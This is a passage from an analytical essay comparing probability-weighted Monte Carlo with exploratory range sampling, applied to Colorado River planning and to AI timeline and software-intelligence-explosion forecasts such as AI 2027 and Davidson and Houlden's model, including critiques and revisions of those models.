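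The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the reservoirs, had to make that choice for its draft environmental impact statement. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes testing each alternative on 400 possible sequences of river flow from five collections. The agency used all 200 sequences from three of the collections. An algorithm selected 200 more from the other two by repeatedly choosing the sequence most different from those already selected, which fills gaps in the coverage.

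Before the algorithm selected from the largest collection, the agency removed 996 of the collection's 5,600 sequences for being too wet, so that "dubious high flows" would not shift the final set towards wetter conditions. An algorithm that looks for unusual sequences would probably have picked some of them. The removal was a judgment about plausibility, and it affects every robustness score based on the 400 sequences.

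The mix of collections also affects the scores. Of the 400 sequences, 100 come from a collection that combines a long-term drying trend with highly variable flows, and 50 come from one based on a severe 16th-century drought. Together they make up 37.5% of the total. The collection based on flows since 1988 supplies only 36 sequences, or 9%.

If each of the five collections had equal total weight, the post-1988 flows would rise to 20% of the total, the drying and drought collections together would rise to 40%, and the largest collection would fall from 37.5% to 20%. Anyone with the finished results could apply weights like these and check whether the alternatives keep their order.

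### Comparisons with real outcomes

None of these studies shows which method leads to better real-world outcomes. They compare one set of model results with another, so a changed ranking shows that two analyses disagree but not which gives better advice. On the Po, for example, nobody has observed the results of both strengthening the levees and raising them over the same period. A stable ranking can also be wrong if every version of the analysis uses the same faulty model.

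McPhail and colleagues suggest studying the effect on real decisions, starting with simulation games for students, then holding workshops with decision makers, and then examining successful long-term infrastructure plans and running carefully designed pilot studies. Games and workshops could show whether people choose differently when they see evenly sampled futures instead of a forecast. Finding out whether they choose better would take much longer, because a dam lasts for decades. Researchers would also need to follow many comparable decisions made with each method, because only one of the futures a dam's planners considered will happen, and a good result could be luck.

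## AI timeline models that draw from probability distributions

Forecasters can't run a pilot study of advanced AI, so they have to rely on models to predict when it might arrive. The best-known models use probability-weighted Monte Carlo to estimate how likely a milestone is to arrive by a given year.

### From biological anchors to Davidson's takeoff model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors* used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, explains that the report's core has three parts: a probability distribution for the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training would take with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms lower this requirement, and the rate at which the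 largest training runs grow. Each draw from the distribution gives one date, when the largest training run first meets the requirement. This is close to the timeline model T = D/g, with a very wide distribution for D. The median date was 2050, according to the history of such forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) extended this approach to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The simplest version again divides a distance by a speed. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which takes eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. In a fuller simulation, AI speeds up its own development, which cuts the time to about five years.

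The median of the Monte Carlo runs was shorter still, at about three years, and the middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. One reason for the shorter median is that some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AI that can do every task needs only slightly more compute than today's systems, the compute gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks can't be four orders of magnitude. This constraint lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Another reason is that some runs assumed AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A single run using the best guesses would not have shown either effect.

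Davidson's model also gives dates. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a main set of 10,000 runs and an "aggressive" set that changes only the distribution for the compute needed to automate everything:

| | Main runs | Aggressive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute needed | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Chance of full automation before 2030 | just over 10% | about 28% |

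Moving one input's median by five orders of magnitude made the median date ten years earlier and more than doubled the near-term probability. The evidence for either distribution was weak because it came largely from comparisons with brains and evolution.

The other inputs also turned out to be wrong. By 2024 effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, while the model had assumed about 2.5-fold. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the model's forecast moves from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

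### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. Its dates are based on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a company will first have a *superhuman coder*, defined as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

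Their simpler method starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks that people have also done. An AI has an 80% *time horizon* of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour. METR found that the horizon had been doubling at a roughly steady pace. Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. These were their main inputs:

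| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | none (fixed) |
| Time horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time for AI to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
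| Companies' internal lead over public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The intervals describe *lognormal* distributions, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. The median is the same ratio away from both ends of the interval. For example, an interval from one month to 1,200 years has a median of ten years, which is 120 times the low end and 1/120 of the high end.

The forecasters also put probabilities on the shape of the trend. In 45% of Lifland's runs, the doubling time stays constant, which gives exponential growth. In another 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which gives *superexponential* growth. In the last 10%, each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic gave these three shapes probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. For every run, the program drew a shape and a value for each uncertain input, then calculated how much progress was still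 needed. It then simulated progress one day at a time, with AI increasingly speeding up research as it approached the level of a superhuman coder.

Lifland's runs had a median of 2027 and an 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's had the same median and an interval of 2025 to 2033. Their more complex method started with the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and 2032 for professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.

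Lifland and Jurkovic also considered factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, before settling on their own medians of 2030 and 2028, respectively. The published forecast assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major supply chain disruption.

### A growth curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that the superexponential curve largely determined the result. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

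T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 10 × T₀. If the first doubling takes T₀ = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the level a superhuman coder needs.

Lifland's distribution for the required horizon shows how much this matters. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out any help from AI with research, the waiting times are:

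| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The highest required horizon is 14,400 times the lowest. Moving from the lowest to the highest delays the superhuman coder by more than five years at a constant pace, but by only 13 months on the superexponential curve. Lifland was extremely unsure what a superhuman coder would need, but in nearly half the runs that uncertainty hardly affected the date. Sampling the required horizon evenly would not have changed this, because the curve keeps the dates close together however the analyst chooses the inputs.

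A Reddit user tested the model by setting AI's starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the test exposed a flaw. But he thought it mattered little for the actual forecast, because nobody believed the horizon was anywhere near 15 nanoseconds, and the reasons for expecting faster growth apply only once AI can do tasks lasting several minutes.

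The data can't determine which curve is right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible justification, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

titotal also found that the forecasters had fixed the 10% shrinkage in every run, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. And running the model backwards implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

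In the RE-Bench method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates they chose by judgment. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. A reader could easily have thought the dates came directly from the data.

### Lifland's replies and the first revision

Writing for himself and *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several of these points and offered titotal a $500 reward. He agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical runs, and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. He also agreed to clarify that even the "exponential" runs speed up once AI helps with research.

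Lifland rejected the demand to model only what the data support. He argued that a forecast shouldn't leave out AI's effect on AI research just because nobody had measured it well, since that effect probably matters a great deal. He also thought superexponential growth was likely at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He accepted that the particular curve was fairly arbitrary.

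Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. The new version put a distribution on the shrinkage and let superexponential growth begin at a later, uncertain point. Lifland's medians moved to 2029 with the simpler method and 2030 with the more complex one. The two methods still gave roughly a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland reported that ruling out superexponential growth would reduce this chance considerably but leave it above 10%.

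titotal thought the revision made things worse in one respect, because it added equations without testing them against past progress. With so few data points, a more complicated model has more ways to fit the past and still get the future wrong. Mowshowitz also preferred a simpler model, with more uncertainty about how strong the superexponential effect is and when it begins.

Lifland later found another error in the code. The program was supposed to interpolate the amount by which AI speeds up research, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the intended multiplier halfway there is

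1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87.

The code instead gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06, which made the median date about nine months too early. None of the input distributions covered this kind of mistake.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which can do all of an AI company's coding without human programmers. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute this will take, then simulates how quickly a leading company will reach that amount, given its computing power, researchers and help from AI. After that, it tracks AI's *research taste*, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI can replace the researchers too.

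The Monte Carlo runs correlate inputs that the forecasters think are related. For instance, if AI gets better at coding quickly in a run, its research taste is also more likely to improve quickly. As a result, runs with early dates tend to have fast progress afterwards.

With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had put it in January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the date moved by three to five years. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

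- weaker effects from AI's help with research (about two years)
- new estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons (about one year)
- slower growth in computing power and staff (about one year)
- the computing power that experiments require, which the old model had left out (about one year).

The largest change had two causes. First, the old model treated a permanent doubling of research effort as a permanent doubling of the rate of progress. In the new one, ideas become harder to find, so the same effort gradually achieves less. Second, AI that falls short of a superhuman coder speeds up research less in the new model, and the interpolation error in the old code accounts for about half of that reduction. The group says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

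The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old time-horizon model's median date, compared with 50% under the old model. The same group produced both estimates within nine months. The new model's central date, December 2031, was still inside the 80% intervals that Lifland and Jurkovic had published for the time-horizon method.

With Kokotajlo's other inputs held fixed, switching from superexponential to exponential growth in the horizon delays the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as the recent trend suggested, the predicted date under exponential growth is 2030.

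The median of the runs was late 2030, but Lifland moved it to 2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The adjustment also raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Lifland had made a similar correction to the earlier model, moving its median from 2028 to 2030, and considers that correction vindicated.

### The revisions of 2026

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5.

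Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace. METR's data supported the change in doubling time, but the new requirement was Kokotajlo's judgment and could not be confirmed by measurement.

The difference is large enough to change a decision. The government in the earlier example should choose its faster programme if the milestone, here the automated coder, is more than 45% likely to arrive within five years. In December 2025 Lifland's median was more than five years away, which left unclear whether the chance exceeded 45%. By the first quarter of 2026, both forecasters' medians, though two years apart, were less than five years away. Both therefore gave the milestone at least a 50% chance of arriving in time, enough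 to justify the faster programme.

The next update, in mid-2026, changed the dates only slightly but added two ways of estimating them. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters' preferred method uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

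5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months.

Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. But if present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give 44 months. The new method avoids guessing the required time horizon, but it depends heavily on uplift, which researchers have found hard to measure.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the methods use different inputs. It would be more reassuring if different people had chosen those inputs, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its estimates.

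A third forecaster thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Finished runs were then reweighted to match the forecaster's revised beliefs about dates, which also changed the forecast for later milestones.

### Whether to publish a distribution that nobody can pin down

Lifland and several critics debated whether such forecasts should be so precise. Lifland argued that forecasting advanced AI is important and that nobody can include all the relevant factors without guessing some of the inputs. In his view, publishing a model with guesses at least shows other people the reasoning and lets them improve on it. Anyone who disagrees with the inputs of the AI Futures Model can change them on its website.

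One critic was willing to forecast, but not with a single distribution. If a forecaster couldn't justify choosing between 40 and 50 as the median for some input, the critic would keep both numbers and everything between them, which amounts to using imprecise probabilities. The critic still thought the evidence was good enough to reject 2060 as a median date for advanced AI. Another participant objected that someone who uses imprecise probabilities can't state a median at all.

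Lifland agreed that nobody could specify the inputs precisely, but thought this did not make the model less worthwhile. The critic replied that if the beliefs are imprecise, it would be more honest to express them as an imprecise forecast.

The critic's proposal is practical, because Lifland and Jurkovic had already done part of it by publishing their results beside FutureSearch's. The more complex method gave medians from 2027 to 2032, depending on who chose the inputs. But all these forecasters used the same basic model, so the range doesn't reflect disagreement about the model's structure. A fuller set of forecasts would include runs with other growth curves, each reported separately. For the government's decision, the extra precision matters only if some of these forecasts put the chance of an early milestone above 45% and others put it below.

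titotal drew a more radical conclusion, advising people to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they were wrong. This is close to the reasoning behind RDM. Mowshowitz answered that people can't put off their decisions until a model meets the standards of physics, and that probabilities published with their reasons help them decide in the meantime. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Someone can look for a plan that works for both early and late dates, and still need to know how likely the early dates are when the plan is expensive.

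### How the forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of AI have been too early and others too late. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on a comparison of computers' processing power with the brain's. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same comparison to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, and they have kept to those dates. The AI Futures Project thinks these old forecasts have held up well compared with what most people at the time would have said.

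Davidson's model greatly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. In the months before the first update of 2026, AI also improved at coding faster than the AI Futures Project had expected.

*AI 2027* made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by mid-2026 it had raised the estimate to 70–90%. Moving every date earlier to correct for Davidson's miss would have made this forecast worse.

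A point prediction that misses badly doesn't show whether the forecaster was overconfident. Suppose someone predicts that the best model will score 30% on a test by the end of the year, and it scores 90%. That result would suggest overconfidence if the forecaster's 90% interval had ended at 60%, but not if it had reached 95%. Misses can also be related, since better models raise both benchmark scores and revenue. Ten forecasts that were all too low may therefore reflect one mistake about the pace of progress. A Monte Carlo model that draws these related quantities independently will produce too few runs in which everything goes faster than expected.

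Ranges can fail in the same way. Suppose an exploratory modeller in 2023 had taken Davidson's growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and tested everything from half to twice that rate. The actual rate of 1.1 would have been outside the range, so every run would have been too slow, and reweighting the runs could not have corrected this. A forecaster with a long-tailed distribution would have had at least a few runs near the true value. A range of 0 to 100% for a test score is certain to include the true value, but it is useless to a planner.

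Stating probabilities lets people compare forecasters afterwards, although a single outcome often reveals little. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, a forecast that can be scored only once someone defines "crazy". Suppose a rival said 3%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence will favour the rival by a factor of only 1.07, because the rival gave that outcome a 97% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 91%. If it does happen, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by a factor of three.

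The automated coder is better defined, but forecasts of its arrival will also be hard to score. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong. In the meantime, forecasters can check time horizons, coding uplift and revenue every few months, and the revisions of 2026 came partly from such checks. Forecasters can use these measurements to test how fast AI is improving, but not to determine what level it has to reach before a company no longer needs its programmers.

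## AI takeoff models that sample ranges

Takeoff models start where timeline models stop and are used to estimate how fast AI will improve once it does the research itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a method that seems to fit both approaches. They choose a lowest and a highest value for each input, spread the runs evenly between them (mostly on a log scale), and report shares of runs as probabilities.

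The model begins when a company first uses AI that fully automates AI research, defined as AI that can replace each human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It then holds computing power fixed and simulates only improvements in *software*, meaning everything that improves AI other than more computing power, including algorithms and data. Better software produces more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period of very rapid progress driven by this loop.

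| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means about a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that growth to software, so software alone must make six years of its usual progress to produce three years' worth overall. They round the one-year results to 60% and 20% and warn readers not to trust more than one significant figure.

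### How a run works

The model has three main inputs and a fourth that affects how strongly progress speeds up or slows down:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to adding researchers in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

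Davidson and Houlden sample the speed-up, r and p log-uniformly and the distance uniformly. The distance, like D in the timeline model, is already on a log scale.

They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. A speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

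The value of r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the model, AI supplies the research effort, so each doubling of software also doubles the number of researchers, or raises their ability by an equivalent amount. Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limits of software and progress stops.

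With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about 15 doublings. Progress speeds up by roughly 30% and then slows down. The first year contains about 35 doublings, and eight doublings equal a year of overall progress, so the company makes a little over four years of overall progress in that year.

The initial speed-up accounts for much of the one-year result. At a steady pace, three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32. Ten years of progress requires a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities are close to the published ones because, over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other. Acceleration matters more over four months, when a steady pace would give a 21% chance of three years' progress and no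 chance of ten, compared with the published 41% and 12%.

### The scale of r

Progress accelerates at first if r is above 1. On a log scale, the part of the range from 1 to 3.6 is

ln 3.6 / ln(3.6/0.4) = 0.58

of the whole, which matches the "~60%" that Davidson and Houlden report. Someone who knew only the two ends of the range could have spread the runs differently. For example, they could have sampled 1/r evenly, which is the number of times research effort has to double for software to double once.

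| Quantity sampled evenly | Median r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Chance of 3 years' progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| log r, as published | 1.2 | 58% | about 55% |
| r | 2.0 | 2.6/3.2 = 81% | about 76% |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 0.722/2.222 = 32.5% | about 31% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published equations with p and the distance held at their medians, so its first entry differs slightly from 57%. All three rows use the same range endpoints, but the headline result varies from less than a third to more than three quarters.

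An analyst who had only a range for r would face the problem of hidden weights again, but Davidson and Houlden first estimated a median of 1.2 and then set the ends of the range three times lower and three times higher. Sampling r evenly would move the median to 2.0, and sampling 1/r evenly would move it to 0.72, so either would contradict their estimate. If the median stays at 1.2, the shape of the distribution makes little difference to the probability that r exceeds 1. A bell curve on the log scale, with 90% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6, gives 61%, compared with 58% for even sampling on that scale.

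In the growth model behind Davidson and Houlden's equations, r equals p divided by β, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Critics might therefore object that they should sample p and β, the more basic quantities, and calculate r from them. Davidson and Houlden reply that the best evidence is about r, since people can compare the growth of research effort with the growth of software. A high p should therefore come with a high β, so that r still fits this evidence. The choice would barely affect the chance of acceleration. If they sampled β independently of p, log-uniformly within a factor of three of its median of 0.25, r would still have a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

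These distributions represent beliefs about how likely each value is, so the model is a probability-weighted Monte Carlo even though its inputs look like plausible ranges. Its probabilities are only as reliable as the judgments used to set the medians and the ends of the ranges.

### The evidence behind the medians

Davidson and Houlden reached the median for r in several steps:

| Step | r after the step |
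|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Other improvements come after training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Researchers no longer get more computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains from ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

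The starting point is a measurement, but most of the later steps involve judgment. For the second step, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Changing only this adjustment, one of five, to 1.7 would give a final median of about 1.0 and a 51% chance of acceleration, while changing it to 2.5 would give a median of about 1.5 and a 68% chance.

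Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in four ways. Researchers estimated 10 when asked directly. Asking them about separate sources of speed-up gave 28, and asking how much each person would slow down with less computing power gave 21. A simple economic model gave 15. They chose a median of 8, which is below all four estimates. They explain that weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements already, and say that they are erring on the conservative side.

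The first reason is evidence about the speed-up. The second doesn't belong in a forecast, because a forecaster who deliberately aims low is no longer reporting a best estimate. With a median of 15 and the same fourfold spread on either side, the chance of a speed-up of at least 6 would be 83% instead of 60%. The assumption that computing power stays constant is also conservative, as noted in the paper. The published 57% may therefore be lower than the figure its two authors would give for a real company that keeps adding chips.

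### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits has the weakest evidence. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ floating-point operations, and they estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴. The AI would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner, and they widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

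They next estimate how much better than a human a learner could be:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | at least 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
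| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match a human gives the range of 6 to 16.

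The uniform distribution doesn't follow from the seven estimates. If each gain were log-uniform and independent, their total would exceed ten orders of magnitude about a quarter of the time and fall below six less than 2% of the time. The chosen distribution assigns no probability to totals above ten and about a third to totals below six (before adding the gap between AI and human learning). Overlap between the gains is a reason to lower the total, but it doesn't determine by how much.

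Several readers thought the range was too narrow. One asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold improvement, rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Another pointed out that the high ends multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 given in an earlier version of the paper. Davidson corrected the total but left the upper limit at 10, so the limit depended little on that total.

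Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater than the Monte Carlo inputs reflected, and that a wider range would give more probability to very dramatic explosions. He did not consider this a flaw, because people are very uncertain about the limits and a model's results should reflect that. When he raised the upper limit on improvements over human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose from around 15% to around 25%, and the chance of 15 years' progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

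Three years' progress uses up three orders of magnitude, and every run has at least six available. Ten years' progress uses up ten, but 40% of the original runs have fewer than ten available. The three-year result is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the limits than the ten-year result.

The upper limit also determines one of the paper's main conclusions before any simulation is run. Davidson and Houlden write that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm shift. No run could have shown otherwise, because none has more than 16 years' worth of progress left before reaching the limits. They acknowledge that 30 years' progress would require 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. The conclusion is best treated as a judgment about the limits of software, which more simulation runs would not test.

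Davidson and Houlden also tried two other versions of the model. In one, the company has to use some of its software gains to train new systems faster, and the results barely change. In the other, AI gradually speeds up research before it can fully automate it. They start that version earlier, when r has a median of 1.7 and software is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude from its limits. It gives a 59% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten years' progress. The latter is up from 17% in their comparison runs. Both 17% and 32% fit their description of the larger explosion as "somewhat unlikely", but a planner might respond quite differently to them.

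One reader worried that the equations and simulations would make the forecast look better supported than it was. Davidson partly agreed and added warnings about guesswork, but kept the Monte Carlo for much the same reasons Lifland gave for publishing timeline models with guessed inputs.

### AI studies that decline to give likelihoods

Few studies apply exploratory modelling to advanced AI, and most work so far consists of proposals. In *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), Max Reddel proposed using methods that planners developed for deep uncertainty. Reddel had argued earlier that people may know a plausible range of dates for advanced AI without knowing how likely each date is.

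The proposal starts with an *agent-based model*, in which simulated governments, companies and citizens follow their own rules and respond to one another. As in RDM, analysts would search the plausible ranges for scenarios that go badly. For each one, an algorithm would search for combinations of policies that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. The analysts would then test these combinations on tens of thousands of other scenarios and keep those that do acceptably well in most.

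Reddel sketches two applications, one to fairness between demographic groups and one to existential risk, but calls them very rough and built neither model. The sketches leave out the hardest steps, including deciding how a simulated company would respond to regulation and what range to give the speed of takeoff. A commenter asked how the proposal differed from MTAIR, a project that planned to combine expert opinions into probabilities for AI outcomes. Both projects aimed to help people choose policies, so it would have been useful to compare the two approaches on the same model.

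In a comment on *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, Reddel agreed that the concern about choosing scenarios arbitrarily is justified and that concentrating on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. Reddel replied that researchers use both formal methods and judgment calls to select relevant scenarios. But anyone who excludes a scenario as too unrealistic is already roughly judging its likelihood.

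RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied Robust Decision Making to thousands of possible futures for an economy with rapidly advancing AI. The model distinguishes AI that replaces human workers from AI that improves work already done by machines. Sytsma used it to study how governments can maintain growth while limiting wealth inequality. This is the closest AI counterpart to the water and climate studies, but it concerns automation policy, not how fast AI improves.

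RAND has also run exercises about advanced AI, but with human players instead of ensembles of model runs. Girven describes 52 sessions in which officials, researchers and business leaders responded to one of nine crisis scenarios. The goal was to prepare for such crises, not to predict them. Repeating a scenario with different players shows how people's decisions vary, but nine scenarios can't cover the combinations of even a few uncertain inputs.

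Delft University of Technology, where much of this field's research takes place, has so far contributed mainly software. Its EMA Workbench runs a model over many combinations of inputs and searches for those that cause a policy to fail. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, suggests using it to test the strategies of AI policy organisations against events such as a blockade of Taiwan. The proposal's author knew of nobody who was doing this for AI governance. Sytsma's study is a partial exception, but very little such work exists. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a 2025 paper, calls simulation one of the most underused tools in the field.

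Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), does not fit neatly into either approach. It models a loop in which investment buys computing power and research, the resulting AI automates more tasks, and economic growth then funds more investment. On a website, users can change inputs such as the computing power required for full automation and see the effects on output, investment and automation. The accompanying paper lists plausible ranges for the inputs and explains the preset values.

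Users can explore the model without assigning probabilities, but someone who moves a few sliders will see only a handful of combinations, probably close to the presets. An exploratory study would run it across all the ranges.

*GATE* also has an optional module that represents investors' uncertainty, which is separate from the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs. In the module, investors are unsure how much computing power automation will take, and they revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. Their beliefs affect how much they invest, which changes the simulated economy. An analyst could use the module whether sampling ranges evenly or weighting inputs by probability.

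Adjustable inputs don't make a model exploratory, since Davidson and Houlden and the AI Futures Project also let readers change theirs.

### An exploratory reading of the takeoff model

Davidson and Houlden's equations would suit an exploratory study. Instead of asking how likely three years' progress in one year is, the analyst would ask which inputs produce it. With p and the distance at their medians, the first year contains at least three years' progress if the initial speed-up is high enough for the value of r:

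| r | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | more than 32, so none in the range |
| 0.8 | about 18 |
| 1.0 | about 8 |
| 1.2 | about 5 |
| 1.5 | about 3.5 |
| 2.0 | about 2.5 |
| 3.0 or higher | less than 2, so any in the range |

These thresholds don't depend on whether the analyst samples r, log r or 1/r. They also show that r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large burst of progress. With r at 0.8, progress slows from the start, but a speed-up of 20 still brings three years' progress in the first year. With r at 1.2 and a speed-up of 3, progress accelerates at first but doesn't produce a large burst.

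A government could use the table to decide what to monitor. If AI already made software research five times as fast, the government would want to know whether r was closer to 1.0 or 1.5. The thresholds also depend on p and the distance, so a full study would vary all four inputs.

### The two practices side by side

The table applies both practices to the same takeoff model.

| | Even sampling without likelihoods | Probability-weighted Monte Carlo |
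|---|---|---|
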